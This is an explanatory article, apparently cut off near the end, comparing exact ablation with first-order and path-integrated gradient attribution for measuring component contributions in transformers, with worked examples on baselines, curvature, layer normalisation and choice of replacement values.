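# Exact Ablation and Gradient-Based Approximations for Measuring What a Component Contributes to a Neural Network

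## What do ablation, gradients and path integrals each measure?

Ablation, gradient attribution and path-integrated attribution measure how much one part of a neural network contributes to what the network computes. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Ablation removes the part and reruns the network. The gradient methods leave the network whole and use derivatives to estimate the part's effect, which is much faster when there are thousands of parts. Researchers often use these estimates in place of ablation, so it matters what each method measures and when their results should agree.

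Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, and it leans heavily on one feature of that architecture.

### The residual stream and its inflows

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, made of many simple units called neurons) transform the vector at a single position. Each head and each MLP layer computes a new vector and adds it to the old one.

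*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the accumulating vector the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result back. An addition stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative, so a much later layer can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote.

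The sum can be split into parts smaller than whole layers. An attention layer is usually described as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the product equals a sum of separate head outputs. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits MLP layers in the same way, writing each neuron's addition as its activation, a single number, times a fixed vector of weights. Oskin's main model copies the architecture of GPT-2 small, with twelve layers, twelve heads per layer, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer and a stream 768 numbers wide. In this model, the vector that reaches the readout, the last step before a prediction, is therefore the sum of the embeddings, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, and each MLP output is a sum over 3,072 neurons.

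Now pick any later point in the network and call whatever computes from the stream at that point the reader. It may be one neuron, one layer, or everything from there up to the output. Its input is

x = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n,

with one term for each earlier component and one for the embedding. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a whole attribution method on this identity. The vector x_j is component j's inflow to the reader. "Inflow" is just a plain word for it and has no standing as a technical term; Chen and colleagues speak of component outputs, and other authors of contributions or writes.

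GPT-2 and similar models apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size, before each layer computes anything from it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their exposition because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a variable scaling. That scaling matters for ablation because it depends on the whole sum, so removing one inflow also rescales all the others. The simplest way to handle this is to let x stand for the sum before normalisation and to count the normalisation as part of the reader.

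### The metric

To measure a contribution, the researcher has to choose the quantity being contributed to. This quantity, the metric f, is a single number that the reader computes from x. If the reader is one neuron, f might be that neuron's activation. If the reader is the rest of the network, f is usually a property of the prediction.

A common example is the indirect object identification task. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the metric. This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities and is nearly a linear function of the final residual stream. It also cancels anything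 that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of parts of the model that only detect that a name should come next.

The choice affects the result. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and in Nanda's example a fixed bias in the model favours it by about 1 logit, compared with a total difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes the bias. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes in its limitations that patching effects are relative to a chosen intervention and a chosen output metric, so a component's contribution depends on both.

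### Three formulas

Exact ablation of component j is

A_j = f(x) − f(x − x_j).

The researcher runs the network once and stores what every component added. She then subtracts x_j from the reader's input, leaves the other inflows unchanged, recomputes the reader and records the drop in the metric as A_j. A positive A_j means that the component was raising the metric. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses the older statistical name for this procedure, leave-one-out. A_j is the exact effect of this particular removal, which may not be the experiment one wanted. Subtracting the whole inflow replaces it with zero, and other replacement values give different results.

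The first-order score needs a gradient. Imagine nudging one of the 768 numbers in x by a tiny amount and watching the metric. The ratio between the change in f and the size of the nudge is the slope of f in that coordinate. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of all 768 slopes at the current input. A single backward pass, the procedure that also drives the training of networks, computes the whole list. The score is then

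G_j = ∇f(x) · x_j,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. In effect G_j is a forecast. If the slopes at x stayed the same all the way down to x − x_j, removing the component would lower the metric by exactly G_j.

Slopes do change along the way, and the path-integrated score takes that into account by averaging them. Choose a baseline x′, an input to compare x with, and draw a straight line from x′ to x. Then

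P_j = x_j · (the average of ∇f over that line).

In practice, the average uses a modest number of evenly spaced points. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies the method to the connections inside a language model, evaluates the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end, so the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps without extra computation. The line's starting point matters more, because A_j measures the change from x − x_j, and a path from anywhere else measures a different change.

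### When the three agree

Suppose the stream is two numbers wide and the reader computes f(a, b) = 2a − b. Three inflows arrive: (1, 0) from the embedding, (3, 1) from an attention head and (−1, 2) from an MLP layer. They add up to x = (3, 3), so f(x) = 3.

Removing the head changes the input to (0, 2), where the metric is −2, so the exact ablation is 3 − (−2) = 5. The gradient of this reader is (2, −1) everywhere, since the metric always rises by 2 per unit of a and falls by 1 per unit of b. The first-order score is therefore 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The path-integrated score is also 5, whatever the path's baseline, because averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged.

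| Component | Inflow x_j | f(x − x_j) | A_j | G_j | P_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention head | (3, 1) | −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 2) | 7 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The scores also sum to 3, the value of the metric. The methods agree when the reader is linear and they share a baseline, so any disagreement between them comes from curvature or from the choice of baseline.

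The example is close to a real case, because the last step of a transformer is almost linear. Oskin writes a token's logit as a sum of one term per component, plus a share from the embeddings. Each term is the component's addition projected onto the direction that represents the token, divided by the size of the final stream. This differs from an ablation because Oskin's sum uses the size from the actual run, whereas removing a component changes that size and so rescales every other term.

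*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as a case where the gradient fails outright. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. If the input is x = 2 and all of it comes from one component, removing that component takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact ablation is 1. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so the first-order score is also zero, even though the component is responsible for the whole output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input gives ½ × 2 = 1, which matches the exact ablation. A flat region like this, where the gradient is near zero but a large change in the input would still change the output,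 is called saturation.

### Nodes and edges, direct and total effects

"Removing a component" can mean two quite different interventions. Interpretability researchers like to draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the connections through the residual stream, one from every component to every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish ablating a node from ablating an edge. Node ablation takes the component's output away from everything downstream. Edge ablation takes it away from one chosen destination, and every other part of the network still receives it. (They also describe ablating a complete path from input to output, but the number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.)

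The formula f(x) − f(x − x_j) can describe cutting an edge or removing a node, depending on the reader. If the reader is one layer, subtracting x_j from its input cuts an edge. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, defines its exact score this way, as the change in one node's value when the path through another node is corrupted and the other paths stay intact. If the reader is the entire network after component j, the subtraction removes the node. Between these cases, Chen and colleagues subtract a component's vector from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. They did this for 156 components in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

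For example, suppose a head adds 1 unit in the direction that favours "Mary" over "John", a later MLP layer adds half of the amount already in that direction, and the readout takes the sum, 1.5. Cutting the edge from the head to the readout lowers the sum by 1, which is the head's direct effect. Removing the head altogether also leaves the MLP layer with nothing to amplify, so the sum falls by 1.5, which is the head's total effect. The MLP layer's direct and total effects are both 0.5. The direct effects therefore add up to the readout's 1.5, but the total effects add up to 2 because they include the amplified half-unit twice, once for the head and once for the MLP layer. Nanda similarly observes that the first-order scores of the heads in one layer add up to the layer's score, but that adding the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 does not give their joint score.

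Gradients can also measure either total or direct effects. An ordinary derivative of a late quantity with respect to an early one combines the direct route with all the indirect ones, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out. That paper measures only direct effects, on the ground that they give the clearest picture of a part's role. Direct effects can skip layers, so looking just one layer ahead isn't enough. The paper instead blocks the backward pass at every part except the source. In the small example, the gradient from the readout to the head is 1.5 unblocked and 1 blocked. Comparing a blocked gradient with a node ablation would show a large "error" even though both numbers are correct.

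### Where the methods come from

Path-integrated scores began outside this setting. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to know which pixels of an image, or which words of a text, were responsible for a classifier's prediction. Users of linear models had long looked at coefficient times feature value, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of a coefficient, so gradient times input was the obvious candidate. The flat function above was their reason for rejecting it. Their replacement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, for instance a black image, to the actual input. In their notation the attribution to feature i is

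(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that they call completeness. Economists had already used the same construction to share the cost of a joint project among its participants.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies integrated gradients with axioms, and does not present the method as a prediction of what removal would do. The paper considers testing attributions by altering the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the prediction score drops. It rejects this test because an altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Every empirical test the paper considers has trouble distinguishing a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural input. Later work on the insides of networks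 mostly uses removal as the standard for judging gradient scores, so it often evaluates integrated gradients with the kind of test the paper rejected.

The idea needed little change to apply to internal components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* compares its own method with two such adaptations. Neuron conductance measures the flow of attribution through each unit, and internal influence treats a layer's output as if it were the input. The idea applies directly to inflows because they sum to x. The slope of f with respect to any one inflow is therefore ∇f(x), and completeness carries over to the whole set.

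Activation patching is a form of ablation that developed separately. The researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which name occurs twice, and copies a component's output from one run into the other. The earliest examples in the survey by Miller and colleagues are a 2020 study of gender bias, which patched heads and neurons, and a 2022 study that patched whole layers. Each patch needs its own run, so Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every component at once by multiplying the difference between its two stored activations by the gradient of the metric. He offered it as a way to generate hypotheses that would then be checked with more rigorous methods. Authors differ on which run receives the patch. Nanda copies from the clean prompt into the corrupted one and takes the gradient in the corrupted run, whereas Li and Subramani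 (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe patching in the opposite direction. They select components with a hybrid method from 2024, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which keeps the activation difference but averages the gradient over points between the two prompts.

### Two senses of "faithful"

In this literature, "faithful" has different meanings for scores and for circuits. A score is faithful if it estimates a single component's effect with little error or, more loosely, if it ranks the components as exact ablation would. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write a component's activation as a and its replacement as a + δ. The true effect on a metric M is M(a + δ) − M(a), the first-order estimate is the gradient times δ, and the error is the difference between them. Setting a component to zero is the special case where δ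 is −x_j, but the effect and the estimate both change sign because A_j counts a fall in the metric as positive.

Circuit faithfulness concerns a whole set of components. A circuit is a subset of the graph that supposedly carries out some task, and Miller and colleagues define its faithfulness as the extent to which it captures the full model's computation of that task. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the model still does the task. For the task with John and Mary, they divide the remaining logit difference by the full model's. If the correct name leads by 3 logits in the full model and by 2.7 with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 90 per cent of the difference.

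Neither property guarantees the other. Scores that match single removals perfectly may still pick a poor circuit, because each score estimates the effect of removing one component, while the circuit test removes many together. A circuit can also pass its test when the scores that selected it were wrong in size, as long as the right components ranked highest. A claim that a gradient method is "more faithful" could therefore refer to either the scores or the circuit, and readers need to check which improved. If it was the scores, the claim also depends on the gradient and the ablation measuring the same removal.

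## Why must the methods share a baseline before they are compared?

Exact ablation compares the actual input x with x − x_j, the same input without one component's inflow. A path-integrated score can start from any baseline, and published versions often start from a reference input in which every component differs from its actual value. If such a score disagrees with an ablation, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the path method estimated the ablation badly or measured something else, but we can find out with a little calculus.

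### Restoring one inflow along a path

Start the path at the single-component baseline and put the missing inflow back gradually. Write

g(t) = f(x − x_j + t x_j),

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the component is absent, at t = 1 it is fully back, and the other inflows keep their actual values throughout. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(t) = ∇f(x − x_j + t x_j) · x_j.

Averaging this slope over the path gives the dot product of x_j with the average gradient, which is the definition of the path-integrated score P_j. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slope over an interval gives the total change in the function. Therefore

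P_j = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x − x_j) = A_j.

The two numbers are equal however large the inflow is and however nonlinear the reader is. The metric only has to be continuous along the line and differentiable at all but isolated points, so the equality still holds with ReLU kinks. With a replacement value r_j, the path starts at x − x_j + r_j and the gradient is multiplied by x_j − r_j, but the argument is otherwise the same. The argument also covers node ablation, where the reader is the whole rest of the network, as long as the backward pass runs through all of it.

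The equality is a special case of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, that variable's attribution must equal the entire difference in output.

The remaining error is numerical, because a computer averages the gradient at finitely many points. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how small this error can be. McCann trained five copies of a two-layer, 104,000-parameter transformer to track nested brackets of three kinds, then replaced the output of each of the ten heads and MLP layers with its mean and recorded the change in the loss. The correlation between the first-order scores and these measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three of the five copies. Path-integrated scores, computed with 32 points on the path and only the tested component moving, correlated with the measured effects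 above 0.9995 in every copy. McCann also ablated the six layers of one version of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, one at a time. The correlations there were 0.05 for the first-order scores and 0.98 for the path-integrated ones.

McCann acknowledges that the near-perfect result is a mathematical identity, so it tests only the numerical integration, not the model. The first-order correlations are informative, but each covers only ten components, or six for Pythia. They show that the estimate can fail badly, but not how often.

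The identity is useful as a check. If a single-component path score and an ablation use the same baseline, reader and metric but give different results, either the path has too few points or the code has a bug. Computing the ablation through the path takes more computation than running it directly, because one rerun of the reader gives A_j, while the path needs a gradient at every point.

### The curvature error

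The first-order score uses only the slope at the end of the path, where t = 1. Expanding the metric around the actual input gives

f(x − x_j) = f(x) − ∇f(x) · x_j + ½ x_jᵀ H x_j − …

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, which describes how each slope changes as the input moves. Putting this into the definition of A_j leaves

G_j − A_j = ½ x_jᵀ H x_j + higher-order terms.

The leading error grows with the square of the inflow, so a component that writes twice as much in the same direction has four times the error. G_j is too large if the metric gets steeper as the inflow returns, because the final slope then exceeds the average slope, and too small if the metric flattens out.

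*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this second-order term is the whole error. In an attention head, the score that determines how much one position attends to another is a query multiplied by a key, and both can depend on the same earlier component. Suppose that component's output is 3 and is multiplied by 4 to give the query and by 5 to give the key. The query is then 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the component's output to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient times the output is 360, because the gradient adds the effect through the query, with the key held at its original value, to the effect through the key, with the query held at its original value. As a function of the component's output u, the product is 20u², whose second derivative is 40,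 so the second-order term is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, which equals the error.

The error term contains only the curvature along component j's own inflow, so interaction between components does not by itself cause this error. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy classifier for pictures of study rooms, with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. Each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The three objects interact, but the output is linear in each variable when the other two are fixed. With all three present, gradient times input gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, which is exactly how much the output falls when each object is removed on its own.

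The curvature at x can also be a poor guide when the bend lies elsewhere on the path. The exact error is

G_j − A_j = ∫₀¹ t g″(t) dt,

the sum of the curvature along the whole path, with a weight that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the saturation example of Sundararajan and colleagues, H is zero at the input x = 2, but halfway along the path from 0 the slope of g drops from 2 to 0. That kink contributes ½ × (−2) = −1, which is the whole error of the first-order score.

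A first-order score also has a baseline, although computing the score doesn't require evaluating the reader there. The baseline determines the vector that multiplies the gradient, which is x_j for removal to zero and x_j − r_j for replacement by r_j. Using the wrong vector causes an error unrelated to curvature. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared first-order scores with mean-replacement ablations in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The average rank correlation was 0.872 for scores built for mean replacement and 0.126 for scores built for zeroing.

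### What changes with a global baseline

Integrated gradients usually uses one baseline for all components. If that baseline is the zero vector, the points on the path are αx, with α running from 0 to 1, so all the inflows grow together. Component j's score is the dot product of x_j with the average of ∇f(αx) over the path. Because the x_j add up to x, the theorem used above shows that the scores add up to f(x) − f(0), so they are complete.

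But every gradient on this path is taken at a point where the other components are also partly missing. An individual score therefore need not equal A_j, and adding steps to the path doesn't bring it closer.

The version of EAP-IG that *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses also changes all the activations at once, because it computes gradients at points between the two prompts. Even with unlimited steps, its score may not equal the effect of patching one component alone. Completeness is not guaranteed either, because the activations inside a network may not move in a straight line when its input does.

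Exact ablations have the opposite weakness. Each A_j is correct for its own removal, but the sum of the A_j may not match any actual change in the metric. Suppose we build the input up from zero by restoring whole inflows one after another. The successive changes in the metric add up to f(x) − f(0) in any order. A_j is the change at the final step when component j is restored last. Only one component can be last in each order, so the ablations of n components are the final steps of n different orders.

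One score per component can't, in general, predict both the effect of removing that component alone and the effect of removing it along with others. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes this point about pairs of inputs. In a linear model, adding the inputs' individual scores correctly predicts the effect of removing any subset of them. When two inputs interact, their scores can't correctly predict both the effects of removing each one alone and the effect of removing them together.

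### Three worked cases

In each case below, the reader computes a simple function of the sum of two inflows, s = x_1 + x_2. The inflows are plain numbers, and removing one means setting it to zero. Each cell gives the first inflow's score, then the second's.

| Metric and inflows | Exact ablation | First-order score | Global path from zero | Single-component path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s², inflows 3 and 1 | 15, 7 | 24, 8 | 12, 4 | 15, 7 |
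| min(s, 1), inflows 3 and 0.2 | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.9375, 0.0625 | 0.8, 0 |
| min(s, 1), inflows 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the metric is the square of the sum s of two inflows, 3 and 1, so it equals 4² = 16. Removing the inflow of 3 lowers the metric to 1, and removing the inflow of 1 lowers it to 9, so the ablation scores are 15 and 7. The slope at s = 4 is 8, so the first-order scores are 8 × 3 = 24 and 8 × 1 = 8. These are too high by 9 and 1, and both gaps are approximation errors. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the curvature term equals these errors exactly: ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 and ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.

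On the single-component path for the larger inflow, s rises from 1 to 4 and the slope rises from 2 to 8. The average slope is 5, and multiplying it by the change in s, which is 3, gives 15. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 15 with any number of steps, even one, because the slope changes at a constant rate. Taking it at the far end of each of T equal steps gives 15 + 9/T, which is 15.9 for ten steps and 24 for one step, the same as the first-order score.

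The global path runs from s = 0 to s = 4 with an average slope of 4, so its scores are 12 and 4. These differ from the ablation results, but they are exact measures of a different quantity. Expanding the square gives 9 + 1 + 6, where 9 is the effect of the first inflow alone, 1 is that of the second alone, and 6 arises only when both are present. Ablating either inflow removes its own part and the whole shared part, so the results are 9 + 6 = 15 and 1 + 6 = 7. The global path gives each inflow its own part and half of the shared part. The ablation results sum to 22 because they count the shared 6 twice, while the global scores sum to 16.

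**Saturation with one dominant inflow.** The metric rises with s until s = 1 and is flat beyond that. Inflows of 3 and 0.2 give s = 3.2, where the slope is zero, so both first-order scores are zero. This is correct for the small inflow, since removing it leaves s = 3 and the metric stays at 1. But removing the large inflow leaves s = 0.2 and lowers the metric by 0.8, so its score of zero has an approximation error of 0.8.

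The single-component path for the large inflow runs from 0.2 to 3.2 and has a slope of 1 only over the first 0.8 units, so its score is exactly 0.8. Numerical integration with ten midpoints gives 0.9, because three of the ten fall before the kink. When a path crosses a kink, the error of the midpoint rule with n steps can shrink as slowly as 1/n rather than 1/n².

The slope along the global path is 1 for the first 1/3.2 = 0.3125 of its length, so the inflows' attributions are 3 × 0.3125 = 0.9375 and 0.2 × 0.3125 = 0.0625. Both differ from the ablation results, but neither difference is an error. The inflows would produce 1 and 0.2 separately but only 1 together, so their shared effect is −0.2. Each ablation includes all of this shared effect, so the ablations sum to 0.8, less than the metric's value of 1.

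**Saturation with two equal inflows.** Either inflow alone can keep the metric at 1. Removing one leaves s = 2, so both ablation effects are zero. The first-order scores are also zero, and this time both are correct. The global path gives each inflow 0.5, which is its share of the credit for an output of 1 and is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing it. Someone who knows that integrated gradients was designed to cope with saturation might mistake 0.5 for the true effect and the first-order zeros for another failure. Ablating inflows one at a time can't show how to divide the credit when components are redundant, as they sometimes are in trained models.

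### Normalisation and the zero vector

Layer normalisation makes zero a poor global baseline for inflows, even though zero has the natural meaning that no component has written anything. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides by their spread, so doubling the whole stream leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

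Suppose f ignores the scale of its input, so that f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Moving along x doesn't change the metric, so ∇f(x) · x = 0. Because x is the sum of the inflows, their first-order scores add up to zero, whatever the value of the metric. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the result for normalisation that adds ε to the variance, Var, of its inputs. When gradient-times-input scores pass backward through the normalisation, their sum is multiplied by 1 − Var/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the sum remains.

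This cancellation applies when the reader is a single layer with its normalisation, or the final normalisation and the readout. It doesn't apply exactly when the reader is everything after an early layer, because later components add their own vectors to the stream, and doubling x alone would change its size relative to those vectors.

A small example shows the consequences. Let the stream have two coordinates and let a head write (3, 0) and an MLP layer write (0, 4). Simplify the normalisation to division by the stream's length, and let the metric be the first coordinate afterwards:

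f(a, b) = a / √(a² + b² + ε).

The length is 5, so f = 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the head lowers the metric to 0. Removing the MLP layer raises it to 1, because the normalisation then scales only the head's output.

| Score | Head | MLP layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| First-order score | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Global path from zero, ε = 0.01 | 1.98 | −1.38 | 0.6 |
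| Global path from zero, ε = 0.0001 | 2.87 | −2.27 | 0.6 |
| First-order score, normalisation frozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The global scores satisfy completeness in both rows, but they depend heavily on ε, which makes almost no difference to the metric at any ordinary input. This happens because the gradient grows as the stream shrinks. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient of layer normalisation and finds it inversely proportional to the length of the input. A tenth of the way along the path, the gradient is ten times as steep as at the end, and it grows further towards the start until ε becomes noticeable. With ε at 0.0001, the first tenth of the path accounts for 1.98 of the head's score of 2.87. The metric hardly changes after the very start, so the path mostly adds up two large, opposing contributions that cancel.

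Evenly spaced points also sample this path badly. Twenty midpoints would give scores of about 1.9 and −1.9, whose sum is about 0.01 instead of 0.6. A completeness check would catch this error. The head's single-component path, however, runs from (0, 4) to (3, 4), well away from zero, and gives the exact value of 0.6. A single-component path comes near the zero vector only if the remaining inflows almost cancel, or if the removed inflow is at least about as large as their sum and points in almost the opposite direction.

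The usual remedy is to freeze the normalisation by computing the dividing factor in the actual run and treating it as a constant during the backward pass. Ali and colleagues implement this by detaching the factor from the gradient computation. In the example, the metric becomes the linear function a/5, so the scores are 0.6 and 0 from any baseline and along any path. For a readout of logits, freezing gives the same decomposition that Oskin uses.

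With the normalisation factor frozen, the MLP layer's gradient score is 0, while ablating the layer gives −0.4. Edin and colleagues argue for freezing because, when one component is removed, the normalisation amplifies the others and hides part of the effect. They count this as a form of self-repair and want to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. Freezing is reasonable for that purpose, or for measuring direct contributions at a fixed scale, but it doesn't give a better estimate of an ordinary ablation, in which the network recomputes the normalisation. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to freeze the factor in both the gradient and the ablation, or in neither.

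### The case for a global baseline

A global baseline has an advantage when the aim is to divide up a whole output. If a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 logits, one may want to say that a certain group of heads supplies 2 of them. Complete scores allow such statements relative to the chosen baseline, but single ablations don't. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use a model's numeric output and not just its top label, and give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums.

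Deng and colleagues turn this into a standard of fairness. They split an output into effects that belong to one variable and effects that arise from several variables together. A fair method should assign each individual effect entirely to its variable, divide each shared effect only among the variables involved, and count each shared effect exactly once. Their study-room classifier has an output of 5 when all three objects are present. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the others 2 each, a total of 9, because each object is assigned the full shared effect of 2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added, gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same numbers here, and both methods meet all three conditions.

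Methods that treat interchangeable inputs alike can still give different scores, though. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats such inputs alike, but the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, does so too. For min(x_1, x_2) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x_1, the input that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0. The scores differ less in the second worked case, where the Shapley values are 0.9 and 0.1 and the global path gives 0.9375 and 0.0625.

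A more serious objection is that complete scores may not predict how the model would respond to a change. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Such methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. The theorem doesn't show that they usually fail, but it does mean that dividing the output fairly doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about interventions.

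*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* obtains additive scores without a path, by ablating random groups of components. For an image classifier with 2,306 convolutional filters, the method ablates a random tenth of the filters, repeats this 50,000 times, and uses linear regression to give each filter one score. Adding up scores then predicts the output after a group of filters is removed. On three image classifiers, these fitted scores predicted the effects of new group removals better than single ablations, their first-order approximations or the two adaptations of integrated gradients. A fitted score describes a filter's average contribution when other filters are also missing, so it need not match either the effect of ablating that filter alone or the filter's share of the output on a global path.

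## What should replace the removed inflow?

Setting an inflow to zero is only one way to remove it. With a replacement value r_j in its place, the exact ablation is

A_j = f(x) − f(x − x_j + r_j).

The matching first-order score is the dot product of the gradient with x_j − r_j, and the gradient doesn't depend on the replacement value r_j. After one backward pass, switching from zero to a mean, or to any other value, takes one more dot product per component, ∇f(x) · r_j, whereas an exact ablation needs a new run.

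The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Suppose a reader's only input is a component that writes 5 on half of all prompts and 1 on the rest, and the metric is the square of the inflow. On a prompt where the component writes 5, the metric is 25 and its slope is 10.

| Replacement | Value used | Exact ablation | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Mean over prompts | 3 | 16 | 20 |
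| Random other prompt | 5 or 1 | 12 on average | 20 on average |
| Chosen contrasting prompt | 1 | 24 | 40 |
| Optimised constant | 3.61 | 12 | 13.9 |

Each exact figure is right for its own experiment, so the differences in that column aren't errors. The first-order score is 20 for both the mean and random values from other prompts, although their exact effects are 16 and 12. These two scores always match because the first-order score is linear in r_j, so averaging it over many replacement values gives the score for their average. The exact effects can differ when the reader is curved.

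### Zero, means and values from other prompts

Zero ablation measures the effect of everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. A head might always add one fixed vector to the stream, and later layers might depend on it as they depend on a bias. Removing the vector could then ruin the output even though it carries no information about the prompt. Zero is also not a neutral value for most components, since later layers may never have received a stream without that vector. Miller and colleagues warn that both zeros and random noise can push a model's activations well outside their usual range.

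Zero is a natural choice for a network trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, because the network has learned to cope with zeros as missing values. Li and Janson (2024) discuss this case in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* but don't recommend retraining a model just to make zero ablation valid. The retrained network would be a different one, and dropout encourages it to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

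Mean ablation replaces the inflow with its average over a set of prompts, so it removes only the current prompt's deviation from that average. What it removes therefore depends on the set. If every prompt has the form of the John-and-Mary task, every prompt calls for a name, and whatever the model uses to predict that a name comes next largely survives the ablation. Miller and colleagues advise using zero ablation if the circuit should include that mechanism, and mean ablation if the researcher wants to take it for granted and find out how the model picks the right name.

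An average can also be unnatural, like the 3 in the example above, which the component never writes. If a head copies one of two names into the stream, its average output mixes both, and the later layers may never have processed such a mixture.

Values from other prompts avoid that problem because the component actually produces them. Li and Janson call the procedure resample ablation when the other prompt is random and counterfactual ablation when the researcher has matched it to the original. In both cases the combination of inflows is still unnatural, since one comes from one prompt and the rest from another. Using a matched prompt that differs in a single detail keeps the conflict small and narrows the question to the effect of that detail. But researchers have to write suitable pairs for every task, and for some behaviours there may be none. The replacement can also contain information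 useful for the task, because the two prompts share most of their words.

Li and Janson doubt that a replacement for an internal component's output should have to keep the network within its normal range of states. They note that one can usually recover a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer. Because the activations in a trained network nearly determine one another in this way, changing one of them almost always produces a combination that never occurs in normal operation, and hardly any ablation would meet the standard. They ask instead whether the replacement passes misleading information to later computation.

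### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. It can delete the information that the component carried about the prompt. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive conflicting signals that no training input produced.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes two inputs using only the information from one component. Without that information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50 per cent. The loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information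 contributed to the prediction.

Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion by replacing the component's value with the constant that does the least harm on average:

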